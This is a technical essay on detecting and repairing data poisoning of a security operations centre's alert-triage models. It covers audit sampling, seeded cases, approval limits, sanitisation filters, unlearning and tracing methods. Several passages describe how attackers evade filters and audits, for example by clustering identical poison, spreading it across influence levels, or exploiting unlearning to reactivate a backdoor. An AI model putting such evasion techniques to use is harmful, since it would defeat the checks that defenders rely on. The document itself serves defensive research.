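Suppose a SOC closes 10,000 alerts in a quarter and escalates 100, and senior analysts confirm ten of the escalated alerts as attacks. An intruder using a stolen analyst account has also closed 20 alerts about real attacks. If we count only the alerts that somebody investigated, the SOC appears to have caught all ten attacks, but it actually caught ten of 30.

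The same gap appears wherever an earlier decision determines which outcomes people can see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have failed to appear for trial. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this problem for machine learning in 2017 under the name selective labels. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when only selected patients get the definitive test.

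Fraud detection has the opposite blind spot. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes systems in which nobody verifies the transactions that the model classes as fraud, but the ones it lets through eventually prove honest or fraudulent. A SOC can't count on missed thefts coming to light, because an intruder who copies files leaves the originals in place.

### Which closed alerts to check again

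The simplest remedy is for a second analyst to re-review a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the earlier verdicts. If a share p of all closures is wrong, the chance that n re-reviews find no error is about

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of closures are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 5% chance of including none of them. So if 300 re-reviews find no wrong closures, the SOC can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its closures are wrong. But 1% of 10,000 alerts is 100, and the thief closed only 20. A random sample of 300 misses all 20 of them 54% of the time.

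The SOC can do much better if it knows which corrections changed the system most. The thief wanted to lower the prior of one rule, so assume that the 20 false closures are among the 200 corrections that moved that prior most. If an analyst re-reviews 30 of the 200, the chance of missing every false one is

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (151/171) = 3%

| Sample | Alerts re-reviewed | Chance of finding at least one of the 20 |
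|---|---|---|
| Random, from all 10,000 | 30 | 6% |
| Random, from all 10,000 | 300 | 46% |
| Random, from all 10,000 | 1,600 | 97% |
| Random, from the 200 most influential | 30 | 97% |

The SOC should therefore audit influential corrections at a higher rate than the rest. It can still keep a random sample to catch errors that nobody thought to look for. If it spends 30 of its 300 re-reviews on the influential corrections and 270 on the rest, and finds no errors in the 270, it can still put the error rate for the rest below 1.1%. It does have to weight the two samples before combining them. Three false closures among the 30 would imply about 20 among the 200 influential corrections, not 100 among all 10,000.

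These figures hold only if the second analyst recognises every false closure. With a recognition rate of 80%, the chance of finding at least one falls from 97% to 93% for the influential sample, and from 46% to 38% for the random sample of 300.

The SOC should measure the influence of corrections in groups, by calculating what would happen if the system deleted all those from one account or all those from one day. In the uncapped login example, deleting one of the 950 false verdicts would change the prior by only 0.001 in log-odds, so no single verdict looks important, but deleting all of them would change it by 3.66.

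An attacker who expects such an audit can spread the false verdicts over many priors, but then each prior barely moves. A new rule is more vulnerable because it has only its ten pseudo-counts, so one false verdict shifts its prior by 0.18, compared with 0.04 in the login example.

Re-review is unlikely to catch an intruder who triggers harmless alerts for honest analysts to dismiss, because a second analyst would dismiss them too. An auditor investigating a large shift might still notice that a single machine caused most of the alerts behind it, and ask why.

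### Seeded cases, second approval and release tests

A seeded case is an alert with a known answer that the SOC slips into the queue, such as a replay of an old attack. If one alert in a hundred is a seeded attack, a thief who marks 950 alerts as benign has about one chance in 14,000 of avoiding every seed. The chance is 65% for a thief who stops after 43 verdicts, which is enough to use up a cap of 1. The seeds also have to involve the rule the thief is targeting and look like its usual alerts. Honest analysts will miss some seeds too, so a single miss is weak evidence of poisoning. The system must not learn from verdicts on seeded cases.

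Seeds can test the system as well as the analysts. The SOC could send each rule a test alert every day and check that the alert still reaches a person. The alert's evidence has to be weak enough for corrections to hide it. In the login example, with a cap of 1, a test alert with evidence of 0.7 would be hidden after 34 false verdicts, before the attacker had reached the cap. This test reveals a dangerous shift even if every verdict that contributed to it was accurate, but it can't identify the cause.

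The SOC can require a second person to approve corrections that have a large effect. The rule should count the total shift since the last approval, because an attacker can divide a large change into many small ones. In the login example, a limit of 0.5 in log-odds would require approval after 17 false verdicts. The approver needs to see what the change would do, for example that it would have closed 140 of last month's alerts, two of which were confirmed as attacks. Blanket suppression rules and edits to a language model's instructions should always need approval, because a single one can have as much effect as hundreds of verdicts.

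The last check before release is to run each updated system on a trusted set of cases. If an update makes the system miss 5% of attacks, there is a 95% chance that it will miss at least one of 60 randomly chosen confirmed attacks. If the update makes it miss only one attack in a thousand, that chance falls to 6%, so the set should include examples of whatever the latest corrections affected most. Comparing the old and new versions case by case is better than comparing their overall accuracy, because a single newly missed attack may be the only sign of poisoning.

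*AI Data Security* (2025) supports such a test. The US National Security Agency wrote this guidance with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It calls for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model, and for feedback to meet the same security standards as training data. CISA drew the guidance to the attention of defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

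### Screening data before training

The guidance also recommends using automatic anomaly detection to remove suspicious data before every training run. This takes much less work than re-review and doesn't require testing each message's effect, as the defense proposed for SpamBayes does, but an attacker can design false data to look normal.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much damage poisoned data can do despite two simple filters. Both filters measure how far a training example is from the centre, or average, of its class. The sphere filter discards examples too far from that centre in any direction. The slab filter measures distance only along the line joining the centres of the two classes, the direction that matters most for telling them apart.

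If the attacker adds poison equal to a share ε of the clean data, the worst training loss is at most

average loss on clean data + ε × largest loss on any example the filter accepts

for whichever model makes this sum smallest. The reason is that the trained model has the lowest total loss on the combined data, so its loss can't exceed that of any other fixed model. Against a fixed model, the attacker can do no worse than repeat the single most harmful example that passes the filter. The bound holds only approximately for new cases. It assumes that training and test errors are similar and that the filter discards little useful clean data.

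Steinhardt and colleagues tested filters that knew the true centre of each class. With 30% poison added, they certified error rates of at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish, and the attacks they tried never pushed the error above 4%. Film reviews were much easier to attack. Adding 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, because the many irrelevant words made poisoned reviews easier to hide.

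Real filters have to estimate the centres from data that may already be poisoned. With 30% poison, the attacker could shift the estimated centres and raise the error on handwritten digits to 40%. A filter for analysts' corrections should therefore estimate what is normal from a trusted set.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, then built attacks to evade five filters. Two were the sphere and slab filters. Of the other three, one discards examples far from their neighbours, another discards examples that a trained model fits badly, and the third discards examples with unusual combinations of features. Each filter removed 5% of the data from each class.

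The attacks place many false examples close together. The neighbour filter measures the distance to the fifth-nearest example, so six identical false examples all look normal, because each has five others at distance zero. To evade the filter for poorly fitting examples, the attacker first chooses a harmful model and then adds only examples that this model fits well. If the attack succeeds, the defender's model fits them well too.

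| Data | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison, after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 3% | 24% |
| Film reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Dogs and fish | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | under 1% | almost no change |

One version of the attack took 27 seconds to raise the error on Enron spam to 17%. Koh and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the clean data and the training method, which few outsiders have. However, the attacks mostly still worked when the defender's settings differed from what the attacker expected. They also note that a false example can pass all the filters and still look strange to a person, which is a good reason to keep human re-review.

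Newer filters for language models have had mixed results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the best found fewer than half. *GradSentry* (2026) describes a filter that examines the changes each example would make to a model during training. It caught all the poisoned examples when applied to the model's output layer, but only 0.4% when applied to one part of an early layer. When applied to some other parts, it caught them all but also flagged about nine harmless examples for every poisoned one.

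*TraceGuard* (2026) explains that a detector's good results may not last, because attackers who know which feature it uses can optimise their data to hide that feature. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a filter for text-summarising models found 90% of the poisoned examples by their influence on the model, but 74% when the attacker spread the poison evenly across levels of influence. Influence-based audits could have the same weakness. A separate test of the finished models still detected every poisoned one, but their average score was only slightly above the threshold (8.1 against 7.5).

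Trying to evade an audit can also weaken an attack. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit that looks for recurring phrases in a model's answers that the original model did not use. When attackers varied their phrases to avoid detection, the attacks on all twelve poisoned models became less effective, and their success rate fell by a median of 56 percentage points. The two attacks that still worked were both detected, though one nearly escaped. The study tested only one family of models, so results might differ for others.

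Another rule in the government guidance is to treat gradual change as more likely to be drift in the data and abrupt change as more likely to be an attack. This is poor advice for systems that learn from feedback, because a patient attacker can keep each change small, as with the slowly growing chaff on the Abilene network.

### Rolling back a prior

Once the SOC knows which corrections are false, it can repair a prior made of counts exactly. In the login example, it deletes the stolen account's 950 verdicts and the prior returns from 25/1,000 to 25/50. This requires a log that records, for every correction:

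- the alert and the verdict
- the account that gave the verdict, and who approved it if approval was necessary
- the time
- the scope, meaning every prior or rule that the correction changed.

Without each correction's source and time, the SOC can't separate the thief's verdicts from honest ones. Without its scope, the SOC might repair the rule's prior but miss those for the host and the user. If the system clips a running total or lets old verdicts fade, the order of corrections also matters, so the SOC has to replay the log from the last point it trusts. It must also recalculate any weights that other accounts earned by agreeing with the thief.

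The guidance from NSA and its partners recommends a cryptographically signed, append-only record of changes. Nobody can then alter an old entry unnoticed, and the SOC cancels a false correction by adding a new entry. A signature shows which account made a change, but an attacker who steals the account can sign changes too.

Even an exact repair corrects only future scores. While the prior was −3.66, the system closed every login alert with evidence between 0.5 and 0.97. The SOC has to rescore those alerts and investigate the ones that now exceed the threshold, so it must keep closed alerts and their evidence. It also can't recover the verdicts that honest analysts would have given on alerts they never saw.

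When the prior is calculated from a count of verdicts, removing only some of the false ones still helps in proportion to how many are removed. If investigators find 760 of the 950 false verdicts, the remaining 190 leave the prior at 0.10. An alert with evidence of 0.9 then scores 0.51, just enough to reach an analyst.

### Tracing and removing poison in a trained network

A neural network has no such list of reasons for each answer, so investigators first have to work out which examples caused an error. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes Poison Forensics, a method that starts from a misclassified case and repeatedly clusters and prunes the training data to find the poisoned examples. It worked less well on unbalanced data, which is a serious weakness for alert triage. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that starts from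 an affected case, traces the examples responsible, and then removes their influence.

If many people contribute data, investigators may prefer to trace the poisoning to a contributor. *UTrace* (2024) scores each contributor's data by approximately removing it from the model and measuring the effect, but it identifies conditions under which clean and poisoned data get similar scores.

Tracing is easier when the model looks up stored text, as a triage model does when it reads analysts' remarks. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a tracing method missed fewer than 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.7% of the clean ones. The SOC can then delete the false remarks. All these methods must start from a known wrong answer, so they depend on audits to find one.

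The surest way to remove the effect of poisoned examples from a network is to retrain it from scratch without them. Because this takes a lot of computation, researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that try to get the same result by adjusting the existing model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of these methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing time of the original training. None consistently did as well as retraining.

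In one test, 1,250 of 50,000 training images contained poison meant to make a model worse at everything:

| Repair | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89% |
| Further training on the clean images | 87% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 64% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43% |
| Reversing the training steps on the poison | 10%, no better than guessing |

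Further training on clean data nearly matches retraining here, but it typically failed against targeted poisoning, the kind that matters most in alert triage. The model's general accuracy recovered, but the attack still worked.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model much further than ordinary ones do, so undoing the change takes more steps. They also move it in a direction that clean data hardly affects, so training on clean data doesn't reverse the change. A common test for traces of particular training examples also suggested that most methods had worked, but a more sensitive test found clear traces. A SOC that tries unlearning should therefore test whether the attack itself still works.

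Other experiments have been more successful. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) reports a method for models that many computers train together without a central server. The method reduced a backdoor's success rate from over 90% to about 10%, the same as in a model retrained from scratch. A partitioned system like Levine and Feizi's is also easier to repair. If each model learns from one analyst's verdicts, the SOC can discard the one that learned from the stolen account.

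Investigators rarely find all the poisoned examples, and retraining can fail when some are missed. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining did not remove the harm even when the defenders knew 80% of the manipulated examples. If defenders found and removed 80% of 500 false examples, 100 would remain, which is more than the 50 to 90 that were enough for the attack to succeed in the fine-tuning test by Souly and colleagues.

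For this reason, some newer methods weaken the parts of a network that matter most to the known poison, in the hope of disabling the unknown poison too. One of them, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a simple backdoor when defenders had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, improved the method and cut the average accuracy loss from 5.7% to 1.4%. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that another method, RELOAD, did better than its competitors when defenders had identified 10% of the manipulated data.

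An attacker can also abuse the repair process. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker plants a weak backdoor, then gets the owners to make the model unlearn selected clean examples. These examples had been suppressing the backdoor, so its success rate rises as the model unlearns them.

A prior made of counts has the same weakness. In the login example, deleting the 20 honest "malicious" verdicts from the counts before the attack would lower the prior as much as adding 100 false "benign" ones. A request to delete corrections therefore needs the same log entry, second approval and release test as a correction with a large effect.
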